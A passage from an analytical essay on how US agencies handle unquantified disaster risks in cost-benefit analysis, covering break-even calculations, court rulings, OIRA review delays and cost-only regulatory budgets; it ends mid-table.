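Agencies have often left extreme risks out of their analyses. Phillips-Robins reported in 2022 that no public regulatory analysis had tried to value pandemic mitigation or the prevention of bioterrorist attacks. Some of the climate models behind the government's estimate of the damage from carbon emissions did not consider extreme outcomes. He adds that the Supreme Court has allowed agencies, in some circumstances, to treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

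Agencies use scenarios, and the NRC's study of reactor filters comes close to a case where no probability can be given, although its staff had a best estimate of the accident frequency. Across the five sets of assumptions, net benefits ranged from −$14.8 million to +$1.5 million per reactor. Under the weighted method, the commissioners should have ordered filters only if α, the weight on the highest net benefit, exceeded 0.91. Neither the commissioners nor the staff had agreed on any such method beforehand.

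Some governments have decided in advance how much precaution they want. The Dutch limit on each resident's risk of death resembles what Farber calls a reliability constraint, which keeps the probability of a specified bad outcome below a set level. Some American statutes require an adequate margin of safety, and the NRC ignores cost when adequate protection requires a measure. An agency applying these standards does not need to choose α, but it still has to judge how likely a dike or a reactor is to fail.

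## Benefits left without a number: break-even analysis and the courts

When agencies cannot estimate the likelihood of a disaster, they rarely use a formal decision rule. More often they describe the benefit in words, give the cost in dollars, and state that the benefit justifies the cost.

### How a missing figure becomes zero

An impact analysis can run to hundreds of pages, so many readers rely on its summary table. In that table, the analyst enters a dollar figure for each effect that has one, writes "not quantified" beside the others, and adds up the figures. In the running example, the total is a $50 million loss, the same total the agency would report if it had found that the rule prevents nothing.

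When the economist Robert Hahn compiled 136 federal rules to see how many passed a cost-benefit test, he deliberately assigned a benefit of zero to dozens for which the agency had not estimated the benefits in dollars, including a rule requiring oil tankers to have double hulls. Richard Parker, a law professor, objected that such benefits may be uncertain but are plainly not zero. Hahn replied that a zero gives agencies a reason to find better numbers, that any other figure would be arbitrary, and that officials should weigh the unquantified effects alongside the total anyway.

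*Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner 2016) sides mostly with Parker. It argues that the incentive is useless where nobody can get the data, and that zero is also a guess, usually a worse one than an experienced official would make. It adds that Hahn's third reason undoes his criticism of the agencies, because if officials may override a negative total by citing unquantified benefits, a negative total does not show that they acted wrongly.

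The two Chicago law professors then went through every major federal rule issued from 2010 to 2013.

| What the agency quantified | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| All costs and benefits | 2 |
| Some costs and some benefits | 48 |
| Costs but no benefits | 36 |
| Benefits but no costs | 9 |
| Neither | 11 |

Of the 106 rules, 47 had no figure for benefits and 20 had none for costs. Such gaps persisted in fiscal year 2023. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* cites OMB's count for that year, in which 36.7 percent of 30 major rules "did not quantify either costs or benefits". The count excludes rules that only transferred federal money.

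Agencies blamed missing data or inadequate models in 77 of the 106 cases. They claimed in only nine that an effect, such as human dignity, was impossible to quantify in principle. Agencies could have obtained some of the missing data. The health department could not fully value a rule on gluten-free labels because it did not know how much labelled food people with coeliac disease eat, although it had run many consumer surveys like the one needed to find out. The Justice Department put the cost of its standards against prison rape at $468.5 million a year and had a money value for each rape prevented, but it had no estimate of how many rapes the standards would prevent.

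It is hard to tell whether the gaps lead to too much regulation or too little, and Masur and Posner suspect both. Rules with a cost figure but no benefit figure averaged about $150 million in costs, against about $750 million for rules with both figures, so the gaps were more common where less money was at stake. But their sample contains only rules that agencies issued, so it omits any rule an agency abandoned because the benefits it could count were too small. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, told them that people used to accuse the NRC of rigging its analyses against regulation by quantifying only the benefits to human health. Masur and Posner could not verify this.

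Masur and Posner found few sizable unquantified costs, and their explanation is convincing. Firms point out the costs that an agency misses, and a court may well strike down a rule if the agency ignores them. The people whom a disaster would harm usually don't know that it would harm them, so they have no trade association to submit figures.

Masur and Posner propose that agencies guess when they lack the data to quantify a benefit. Suppose a chemical causes cancer in rats at enormous doses, some exposed workers have complained of headaches, and nobody has studied its effects on people. Protective masks would cost $1 million. An economist at OIRA might value the masks' benefit at zero, but an inspector with decades of experience may have good reason to think the chemical dangerous. Masur and Posner would let the agency use the inspector's estimate, as long as it sets up a way to test the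 estimate after the rule takes effect and revises it when results arrive.

This works for masks and food labels, where results arrive within a few years. For rare disasters, the agency would still have only the guess, because a decade without a disaster is almost no evidence either way, although near misses and equipment tests might provide some. Farber (2022), in *Unquantified Benefits*, points out that more analysis also takes staff time and money that an agency could have spent on other rules, and that the delay does harm if the rule would do a lot of good.

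### EPA stops pricing deaths from soot and ozone

Agencies can also withdraw numbers they have published for decades. In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a money value on the harm from ozone and fine particles (soot). It explained why in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on combustion turbines, the kind used in gas-burning power plants. According to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), the change applies to every proposal from the agency's air office.

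When the Biden administration tightened the national soot standard, EPA estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026).

EPA argues that single best estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that the air is cleaner and the effects of further reductions are less certain. It doubts whether it should count benefits in places that already meet the national standards. It also objects that reductions in soot and ozone accounted for most of the monetized benefits of many rules aimed at other pollutants. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, said business groups have made this last complaint for years, according to his law firm (Bracewell, 2026). An agency spokeswoman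 said that declining to put a dollar value on health effects does not mean ignoring them.

Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, published a rebuttal titled *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. EPA had published ranges as well as best estimates for decades, using software that calculates both. The national standards reflect a policy judgement about acceptable risk, and the studies behind them found no level below which soot is harmless. EPA also treated costs and benefits differently. It gave six lines to uncertainty about costs, conceded that its cost figures might be too high, and published them anyway.

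Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, made a similar point about ranges to Hirji in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*. Richard Revesz, a law professor who headed OIRA under Biden, told NPR in a story carried by KIOS, *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore when the costs have one. In Random Lengths News' *When Lives Don't Count* (2026), a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice complained that nobody could comment on the change because EPA's proposal had given no hint of it. Four environmental groups have asked the agency to reconsider the turbine rule in a petition published by the Environmental Defense Fund.

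Mondaq partly defends the change on the grounds that it leaves the legal tests in the Clean Air Act untouched. That is correct and limits the damage, but it does not answer the objection about uneven treatment. It is also unclear why the total should exclude a prevented death from soot because the rule that prevents it is aimed at mercury.

The omission also makes repeals look less costly than they are. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that repealing the standards for cars and power plants will add about $780 billion in harm from air pollution, on top of the lost climate benefits.

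The benefits of reducing soot are easier to estimate than those of preventing a catastrophe. Federal agencies have spent hundreds of millions of dollars studying soot, and it kills enough people every year for statisticians to analyze the deaths. If that evidence is too uncertain to support a dollar value, no estimate of the probability of an unprecedented disaster could meet the same standard.

### Finding the break-even point

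An analyst who cannot measure a benefit can still work out how large it must be for the rule to cover its cost. The calculation starts with the yearly cost C and subtracts any benefits B that already have a figure. Dividing the remainder by the loss L from one disaster gives the smallest cut in yearly probability that would make the rule worthwhile:

required cut in yearly probability = (C − B) / L

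In the running example, C is $50 million, B is zero and L is $100 billion, so the required cut is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. If the rule also prevented $20 million a year in losses from ordinary accidents, the required cut would fall to 0.0003.

Few people can judge whether a rule could cut a probability by 0.0005. The analyst can make this easier by assuming what share of the risk the rule removes.

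| Share of the risk that the rule removes | Yearly probability without the rule at which it breaks even |
|---|---|
| All of it | 1 in 2,000 |
| Half | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 200 |
| 1 percent | 1 in 20 |

The last step is to compare the threshold with the evidence. If the rule would halve the risk, the threshold is a probability of 1 in 1,000. The rule passes if credible estimates of the probability run from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500, and fails if they run from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. The range used earlier, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, includes the threshold, so the agency would need to find out whether the probability is above or below 1 in 1,000.

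The 2003 Circular A-4 recommends break-even analysis. When unquantified effects are likely to be important, an agency should work out how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule's net benefits fell to zero. It should also indicate which unquantified effects matter most, and why. The circular leaves the final comparison to the agency's professional judgement. The 2023 version kept the technique, and its draft quoted the Clinton order's statement that effects which are hard to quantify are "nevertheless essential to consider" (OMB 2023). Break-even analysis therefore remained in the guidance both when the circular was revised and when that revision was reversed.

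EPA could apply break-even analysis to soot. Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* puts the cost of the turbine rule at about $22.6 million a year and describes the rule as a slight tightening, although The New York Times calls it a weakening. If it is a tightening, at a VSL of $10 million it would break even by preventing between two and three deaths a year. A reader could judge whether the rule would meet that threshold without knowing the exact number of deaths it would prevent.

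### The drilling rule after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. That October the Interior Department's offshore regulator, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, issued emergency rules for new wells. Operators had to install two mechanical barriers in addition to cement, test that the well casing held, and keep a remotely operated vehicle ready to close the valves on the sea floor.

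BOEMRE (2010) estimated that the rule would cost $183 million a year, most of it for those three requirements. To estimate the benefit, it valued a hypothetical catastrophic spill at $16.3 billion, using clean-up costs and legal settlements from earlier spills. (Masur and Posner write that the agency put no value on avoiding a spill, but this figure is in the rule's published notice.) The agency based the frequency on the one catastrophic blowout among the 4,123 deepwater wells drilled in the Gulf of Mexico. It expected companies to drill 160 more a year, which implies one such spill about every 26 years and an expected loss of $631 million a year.

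The rule's benefits would cover its costs if it removed at least 29 percent of the risk ($183 million divided by $631 million), which means lowering the frequency from one spill in 26 years to about one in 36. The agency had found no study of how much its requirements would reduce the risk, and it invited the public to send evidence.

The break-even threshold is uncertain because it rests on one spill in 4,123 wells. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a spill every five years to a spill every thousand years. If spills occur every five years, the rule needs to remove only 5 percent of the risk to break even. If they occur every thousand years, the expected loss is about $16 million a year, and the rule costs more than the losses it avoids even if it prevents every spill. The count also includes the spill that prompted the rule, which can make the risk look too high, as with the rail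 accident record.

The agency's estimate of the loss, by contrast, is probably too low, because it leaves out effects on health and property values. POGO's *Trump Administration Pulls Punches in Drilling Safety Rollback* reports that BP, the company at the centre of the disaster, had put its own losses at $67 billion by the end of 2018. If that figure replaces the agency's $16.3 billion, the share of the risk the rule must remove to break even falls from 29 percent to 7 percent. But 7 percent is too low, because BP's losses include fines, which are transfers rather than damage.

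BOEMRE also thought its cost figure might be too high, since companies had begun to take some of the same precautions voluntarily. It expected a lower cost to make the rule easier to justify, but those precautions also left less risk for the rule to remove, which weakens the case for it. The final rule cost $130.7 million a year, according to Energy Digital's *Offshore Drilling Safety Rules Finalized*, and that figure would lower the threshold to about 21 percent.

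The agency had decided "as a matter of policy" to adopt any reasonable measure against another such spill, and it considered the cost, about $1.4 million on a deepwater well that costs $90 million to $100 million to drill, "not prohibitive". That judgement was defensible, but it was not based on the threshold, and the agency could have made it without the calculation.

Six years later the department adopted another rule on blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency. It did not know how much this rule would reduce the risk of a spill, so it assumed 1 percent. Krupnick and Echarte (2018), in *The 2016 Blowout Preventer Systems and Well Control Rule*, warned that this placeholder would make a repeal appear to sacrifice almost no benefits. The new requirements cost $698 million over ten years. Resources for the Future's *Measured Modification to BSEE's Well Control Rule*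 explains that the department could use its own figures to claim a net gain of $676 million from repealing them, with the lost protection valued at only $22 million. If the requirements removed a little over 30 percent of the risk, the repeal would produce no net gain. When the department revised the rule in 2019, it concluded that safety would not suffer and did not estimate the cost of additional spills.

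A break-even figure would have been more honest than the 1 percent placeholder. Both reflect the same lack of knowledge, but once a placeholder is in the table, later officials can treat it as a measurement.

### Counterterrorism and the size of the attack

Break-even analysis can also make weak rules look reasonable. The Department of Homeland Security has used it often, because nobody can say how likely a terrorist attack is or how much a given measure lowers the odds. The department can estimate what a large attack would cost, and the larger the attack it assumes, the less a rule has to lower the odds to break even.

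John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, a civil engineer, used the same technique to argue that the United States had spent far too much on domestic security. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) they estimated that annual spending had risen by about $75 billion since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and generously assumed that the increase had removed 45 percent of the risk. If each attack did $100 million of damage, about what a car bomb in Times Square might have done, the increase would break even only if 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, would have occurred without it ($75 billion divided by 45 percent of $100 million). They concluded that officials had focused on worst cases, paid little attention to probability and given in to public fear.

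Their result also depends on the size of the attack. The same formula gives very different thresholds for larger ones.

| Damage per attack | Attacks needed for the spending to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $100 billion | 5 every 3 years |
| $5 trillion | 1 every 30 years |

The risk of a nuclear bomb in a city could therefore justify the whole sum, but only if the spending removed 45 percent of the risk of nuclear terrorism. Much of the money went on measures such as screening airline passengers, which do little to reduce that risk. Mueller and Stewart are right that the total is very hard to justify by the kinds of attack that had actually occurred. They did not reject every measure. In earlier work on aviation, they calculated that strengthened cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, compared with about $180 million for armed air marshals.

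An agency can also use the same disaster to justify many rules. Suppose 20 security rules each cost $500 million a year, and the agency tests each one against a $100 billion attack. To break even, each rule must cut the yearly probability of the attack by 0.005, which may look modest, but all 20 together must cut it by 0.1. If the probability was only 0.05 to begin with, at most ten of the rules can break even at once, yet all 20 may pass when the agency examines them one at a time.

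A break-even figure also doesn't help an agency choose between two versions of a rule. If a $50 million version breaks even by cutting the probability of a catastrophe by 0.0005, and an $80 million version by cutting it by 0.0008, both may pass, but the agency still needs to know how much more protection the second provides. More importantly, the threshold is calculated from the rule's cost and the size of the loss, so it isn't evidence about the probability. An agency that calls its threshold "low" is making an undefended claim about the probability.

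### What judges require

Firms that oppose a rule can ask a court to set it aside, and one obvious argument is that the agency did not quantify some of the benefits. Judges have been more tolerant of such gaps than many agencies fear, though not consistently.

The Supreme Court gave agencies the most leeway in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that certain permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radioactivity into the environment. An environmental group argued that the assumption concealed real uncertainty. The justices upheld it without dissent. The commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, judged it too small to affect the licensing of a reactor, and offset it with cautious figures for other stages of the fuel cycle. The Court added that judges should be most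 deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

The case concerned a law on environmental impact statements, not a cost-benefit test, but it shows that an agency may enter a remote harm as zero, but only if it explains why. In 2008 a federal appeals court in California rejected fuel economy standards because the highway safety agency had put no money value on cutting greenhouse gases. The agency had argued that estimates varied too widely, and the court answered that the value was certainly not zero. Masur and Posner note that such rulings are rare.

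*Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011) made agencies much more nervous. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had issued a rule that let some long-standing shareholders list their own board candidates on the company's ballot. The law requires the SEC to consider a rule's effect on efficiency, competition and the raising of capital. The federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down. It found that the SEC had neither estimated what companies would spend opposing these candidates nor explained why it couldn't, although commenters had sent figures from past contests. The court also found little evidence that the rule would improve companies' performance.

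Three years after that ruling, which seemed to require numbers for everything, the same court was more lenient in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014). Congress had ordered the SEC to make companies disclose whether their products contained minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The SEC had estimated the costs but said it could not quantify the humanitarian benefits. The judges accepted this, holding that an agency need not "measure the immeasurable". The SEC's position was easier to defend than it would have been for a rule the agency had devised itself, because Congress had already decided that the benefits were worth pursuing.

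*Michigan v. EPA* (2015) is often cited as proof that a rule can fail in court because its benefits were left unquantified. EPA had decided, without considering cost, that it was "appropriate and necessary" to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. It later estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year. The only mercury benefit it priced, at about $5 million, was avoiding the loss of intelligence in children whose mothers ate fish from contaminated lakes and rivers while pregnant. EPA described other harms at length, including damage to memory and the heart, but did not put a figure on them. Justice Scalia wrote for a five-justice majority that it would not be rational to impose "billions of dollars in economic costs in return for a few dollars" of benefits.

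The Court faulted EPA for ignoring cost at the first stage, but it expressly declined to require an analysis that gives every advantage and disadvantage a money value, and the rule stayed in force while EPA reconsidered. Masur and Posner therefore overstate the ruling when they call EPA's failure to price most of the mercury benefits fatal to the rule. The justices also did not decide whether EPA could rely on the reduction in soot, which brought the total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year. Still, the ratio of 1,920 to 1 that the majority found so striking existed only because most of the mercury benefits had no number. Holmstead, again from Bracewell, summarizes the law as requiring EPA to consider both costs and benefits, with no enforceable requirement that specifies how.

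Of these rulings, *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) bears most directly on rare disasters. Congress created the council after the 2008 financial crisis and let it place a large financial company under stricter supervision if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The council designated MetLife, an insurer, for this supervision. It described how losses might spread if MetLife were in severe distress, but did not estimate how likely that distress was. A federal district judge in Washington cancelled the designation. She found that the council had committed in its own guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was, and had abandoned that commitment without saying so. She also held, relying on *Michigan*, that the council should have considered what the designation would cost MetLife.

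A regulator that reasons only from the worst case would lose under this ruling. But much of the ruling rests on the council's departure from its own guidance, and another agency could avoid that problem by not making the same promise in its guidance. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it, because the government dropped its appeal in 2018. The council added both requirements to its guidance in 2019 and removed them in 2023.

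Judges thus ask for reasons more often than for numbers, and a break-even analysis is one way to give reasons. Agencies still face uneven pressure, because a company can usually sue over a rule that costs it money, while people who would have been safer under a rule that an agency never wrote can seldom get a court to order it.

### Can anyone price a financial crisis?

MetLife's case belongs to a wider dispute about whether regulators can quantify the benefit of preventing a financial crisis. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015), John Coates, a Harvard law professor, examined six financial rules, including higher capital requirements for banks, and concluded that nobody could produce reliable figures for them. Finance affects the whole economy, and traders change their behaviour in response to each new rule, so past crises are a poor guide to the next one. In his view,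 any figures would be guesses that look more precise than they are, and regulators should weigh the costs and benefits without them. Sunstein partly agrees in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, where he finds cost-benefit analysis "difficult or perhaps impossible" when regulators cannot assign probabilities.

Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl argued in articles published in 2013 and 2014 that financial regulators should quantify costs and benefits, and proposed principles for doing so. A regulator who sets a capital requirement trades safety against cheaper lending, whether or not anyone quantifies the tradeoff. Masur and Posner write more bluntly of weighing costs and benefits without numbers that "we do not understand what that could mean".

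Break-even analysis narrows Coates's disagreement with Posner and Weyl. Suppose that a capital rule costs $20 billion a year by making loans more expensive, and that a banking crisis costs $10 trillion. The rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of a crisis by 0.2 percentage points. If crises happen about once in 25 years, that is a twentieth of the risk, and many bankers would concede that the rule reduces the risk by that much. If a crisis costs only $2 trillion, the rule must remove a quarter of the risk, and its supporters need much better evidence. Coates is probably right that no one can estimate the benefit closely enough to choose between a capital requirement of 10 percent and one of 11 percent. But Posner and Weyl are right that this doesn't justify leaving out the arithmetic, which can at least show when a rule is clearly worthwhile or clearly wasteful.

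When Coates wrote, the SEC and the banking regulators were exempt from OIRA review. The 2025 order ended that exemption for the SEC and for most of what the banking regulators do.

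## Central review offices: delay and caps on regulatory cost

A draft rule must clear OIRA review before it can be challenged in court. OIRA can improve the draft, delay it for years or send it back. Since 2025, agencies have also had to keep the costs of their new rules under a cap, regardless of the rules' benefits.

### What OIRA can do with a draft

In *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, Jeffrey Clark (2025), then OIRA's acting head, explained the procedure to agencies that were new to it. An agency tells OIRA which rules it is planning and which it considers significant, but OIRA decides whether each rule is significant, usually within ten business days. OIRA then circulates each significant draft to other agencies, White House policy councils and government lawyers, who check whether it is lawful, well analysed and consistent with the president's priorities.

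OIRA can clear the draft as it stands or after the agency has made changes. It can also return the draft with a letter explaining what is wrong, for example that the analysis does not justify the standard. OIRA generally publishes these letters, and Clark calls them a last resort.

The agency can also withdraw the draft, which is formally its own decision and requires no such letter. In 2013 the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours stronger regulation, complained that OIRA was using withdrawals to end overdue reviews without having to give reasons. EPA withdrew a proposed list of "chemicals of concern" after 1,214 days in review. The highway safety agency withdrew a rule on rear-view cameras after 583 days, although Congress had ordered the rule.

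OMB's director can extend the 90-day limit on a review once, by up to 30 days. The head of the rulemaking agency can also request an extension, and Executive Order 12866 sets no limit on the length of that extension.

### How long reviews take

Copeland wrote *Length of Rule Reviews by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2013), a study of review delays, for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The table combines figures from ACUS's *Improving the Timeliness of OIRA Regulatory Review* (2013) and from two summaries of Copeland's work, the Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse* and The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013).

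| | Earlier | 2012 | First half of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of review | 50 days (1994–2011) | 79 days | 140 days |
| Reviews longer than 90 days | 68 (2010) | 133 | 93 |
| Agencies averaging over 90 days | 2 (2011) | 7 | 17 |

These averages cover only finished reviews, so they rise when OIRA clears old cases. Part of the 2013 increase therefore reflected progress on the backlog. Between mid-May and mid-September of that year, the number of reviews pending for more than a year fell from 51 to 27. By March 2014 it had fallen to 21, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* (2014), but 14 of those reviews had been pending for more than two years and one for more than three.

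The official figures can also understate the delay. Agency staff told Copeland that OIRA sometimes reviewed drafts informally, occasionally for long periods, before it let agencies submit them. This time does not count towards the 90 days. He also found some evidence that OIRA recorded receipt dates later than the dates on which agencies had sent their drafts.

The best-known delay involved a rule on silica, a mineral dust that scars the lungs of people who cut stone and concrete. OSHA sent its proposal to OIRA in February 2011 and could not publish it until August 2013, 921 days later. Celeste Monforton, a public health lecturer who followed the rule, said in Safety+Health's *Washington Update* that nobody seemed able to explain what had happened in that time. The proposal matched advice from the government's workplace health institute nearly 40 years earlier. During the review, OIRA met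 at least seven labour groups and more than 30 industry groups, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

Senior agency employees told Copeland that reviews slowed because some people in the White House did not want costly or controversial rules to appear in an election year, other agencies took longer to comment, and OIRA was reluctant to return drafts formally. Former OIRA officials also cited a staff shortage. According to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, President Obama's jobs council had noted in 2011 that the office had shrunk by half. Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016), in *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, used records of more than 22,000 reviewed rules to argue that politics and staffing both affect how long reviews take, and that each changes the effect of the other.

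The newest change speeds up repeals. In an autumn 2025 memo, OIRA told agencies that it would normally review a deregulatory action within 28 days, or within 14 if the rule being repealed was unlawful on its face. It also urged agencies to skip public comment on some repeals, according to E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*. OIRA's acting head justified the deadlines by citing the "significant costs" of slow procedure, as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025). But slow procedure also does harm when it delays a good new rule, and new rules are still subject to the 90-day limit.

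### Two accounts of what happens during a review

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor who ran EPA's policy office early in the Obama administration, has described OIRA's review as opaque and many of its delays as political. Brian Wolfman warned on a consumer law blog that rules can "be delayed for years or die at OIRA". Steinzor (2012) proposed abolishing White House review of individual rules, because presidents can already control agencies through the people they appoint to run them.

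Sunstein, drawing on his years at OIRA, gave a very different account. In *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2013), he wrote that the office mainly collects information scattered across the government, so that an agency hears from everyone who knows something relevant before it commits itself. If EPA drafts a rule on power plants, for instance, the Energy Department may know that the rule would endanger the electricity supply. He also wrote, in *What OIRA Really Does* (2013), that getting lawyers across the executive branch to settle legal questions is more central to OIRA's daily work than cost-benefit analysis. Legal Planet's *Confessions of a Regulatory Czar* (2013) found it remarkable that he did not base his defence of OIRA on cost-benefit analysis or presidential authority.

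The Center for Effective Government replied that agencies and public interest groups give a different account, and that most of the outsiders who meet OIRA's staff represent regulated industries. Sunstein maintains that these meetings have little influence on the result.

Sunstein's account is plausible for most reviews, which for many years took less than two months on average. It does not explain why the silica rule's review took 921 days, since the government's main experts on silica already worked for OSHA or its sister institute. The two accounts are also compatible, because every office that OIRA consults can object, and one that dislikes a rule for political reasons can stall it by asking for more information. Since these exchanges are confidential, outsiders cannot tell a useful consultation from a political delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* notes that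 critics have at different times called OIRA too active and too passive.

### What a year of delay costs

At a starting probability of 1 in 500, the rule in the running example has net benefits of $50 million a year, so each year of delay costs society $50 million. A year of delay costs $450 million at 1 in 100 and nothing at 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 5,000, it saves $40 million because the rule's costs exceed its benefits.

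Delay can still be worthwhile if the review improves the rule. At 1 in 500, a 90-day review costs about $12 million. If OIRA trims $1 million a year from firms' costs without weakening the protection, that saving is worth about $14 million today at a discount rate of 7 percent, which is more than the review cost. A review as long as the one for silica would cost about $126 million. To justify it, OIRA would have to trim nearly $9 million a year, or almost 18 percent of the rule's cost.

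Delaying this rule by a year saves firms $50 million and raises the chance of the disaster by 1 in 1,000, so the delay will almost certainly appear to have done no harm. The harm from delaying the silica rule was easier to see, because silica dust makes people ill every year. Even so, OIRA took two and a half years to review it.

The same figures apply to each year by which OIRA speeds up this rule's repeal, so cost-benefit analysis gives no general reason to review repeals three times as fast as new rules.

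### When it pays to wait

In the example so far, the agency learns nothing during the delay. If it expects to learn more, waiting can be better even for a rule that passes a cost-benefit test today. Economists call this the option value of waiting, and it depends on the rule requiring spending that nobody can recover.

Suppose firms must build equipment that has a one-time cost of $1 billion, lasts forever and has no other use. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that cost equals $50 million a year. The yearly probability of the $100 billion disaster is either 1 in 250 or 1 in 10,000, and the agency thinks these are equally likely. The equipment halves the probability, so it prevents $200 million of expected loss a year in the first case and $5 million in the second. At 5 percent, those benefits are worth $4 billion and $100 million today. Suppose also that a research project will reveal the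 true probability in a year.

| True yearly probability | Net benefit of adopting now | Net benefit of waiting a year, then deciding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 250 | $3.00 billion | $2.86 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | −$0.90 billion | Zero |
| Average | $1.05 billion | $1.43 billion |

Adopting the rule now is worth $1.05 billion on average, but waiting is worth $380 million more, because the agency avoids wasting $1 billion if the disaster turns out to be unlikely. This calculation includes the expected loss from a disaster during the year of waiting.

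Waiting loses this advantage if firms can stop paying when a rule is repealed. If they hired inspectors for $50 million a year instead of building equipment, the agency could adopt the rule at once and repeal it if the research showed that the risk was low. Adopting the rule at once would be worth about $50 million more than waiting. Firms could also stop much of their spending on testing, reporting and monitoring, so regulators have less reason to delay those requirements than to delay one that makes firms rebuild a factory.

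Waiting is the better choice only if it also produces evidence reasonably soon. In the example, the research has to finish within about seven years. Ten years without a disaster would lower the agency's confidence that the higher probability is correct from 50 percent to only 49 percent, so useful evidence would have to come from research or near misses.

If the possible loss is large enough, no evidence about the probability would change the decision. If the loss would be $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the equipment breaks even at the lower probability and is worth $39 billion at the higher one. The agency therefore has nothing to gain from the research, and a year's delay costs about $930 million on average.

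The calculation also assumes that money can measure the disaster and that society recovers from it. An agency can repeal an unnecessary rule, though the equipment is wasted, but extinctions and deaths are permanent. This is why Sunstein argues, as described earlier, that regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing an irreversible harm. Rules can have irreversible effects too. An industry that moves abroad may not come back, and a firm that abandons a line of research may lose the people who understood it. An agency therefore has to compare the permanent losses that could result from acting and from waiting.

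None of this justifies a delay in which nobody is gathering evidence. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2013), a research centre at New York University, advised that when OIRA lacks information about a rule, it should either announce a timetable for getting the information or return the rule so that the agency can collect it. ACUS recommended that if a review lasts more than 180 days, OIRA should explain why to the public or send the rule back. Either practice would make it easier to see whether a delay had a purpose.

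### Caps that count only costs

A regulatory budget caps the total compliance cost of new rules without counting their benefits. President Trump first introduced one in 2017, along with a requirement to remove two rules for each new one. His Executive Order 14192 of January 2025 is much stricter. It requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten to repeal (Federal Register, 2025). For fiscal year 2025, the total cost of new regulations, minus savings from repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". From fiscal year 2026, OMB's director sets a yearly cost allowance for each agency, which may be positive or negative.

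The order does not apply where the law requires otherwise, and it exempts regulations on national security, homeland security, foreign affairs and immigration. The director can exempt others. A rule to prevent terrorist attacks may therefore be exempt from the cap, while a rule to prevent equally damaging industrial accidents probably would not be.

For this purpose, OIRA assumes that a rule lasts forever and discounts its costs at 7 percent, so the $50 million rule would count as a cost of about $714 million. At a probability of 1 in 500, the losses it prevents are worth twice as much, but they are not counted in the score.

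| Effect per year | Cost-benefit analysis | Regulatory budget |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | −$50 million | −$50 million |
| Expected disaster losses prevented | +$100 million | Not counted |
| Result | +$50 million | −$50 million |

If the rule instead removed the entire risk for $60 million a year, its net benefit would rise to $140 million, but only the extra $10 million in cost would count under the budget. An agency that repealed the original rule would record a saving of $50 million a year, no matter how likely the disaster was.

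The agency also has to find rules to repeal. Suppose it offsets the new rule by dropping ten old ones that together cost $50 million a year. Its net score is then zero, regardless of how much harm the old rules prevented. Society gains $80 million a year from the exchange if they prevented only $20 million of harm, but loses $50 million if they prevented $150 million.

The cap treats every protective rule this way, whether the rule prevents everyday injuries or a catastrophe. An agency can ask the director for an exception, but this is probably easier when it can point to people who die every year than when it must describe a disaster that has never happened.

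### The result for fiscal year 2025

OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports that agencies completed 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory ones in the first eight months of the administration, a ratio of 129 to 1. It puts the savings at $211.8 billion in present value. At OIRA's discount rate of 7 percent, that is about $14.8 billion a year.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) disputes both figures. OIRA counts deregulatory actions of any size, but counts new regulations only if they are significant and impose costs. Of the 646 actions, 428 changed guidance documents, policy letters and internal papers, which new administrations routinely reverse. The other 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, but most of those removed text about programmes that had already ended. Three departments claimed 92 percent of the savings.

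| Department | Savings claimed | Findings of the GW Regulatory Studies Center |
|---|---|---|
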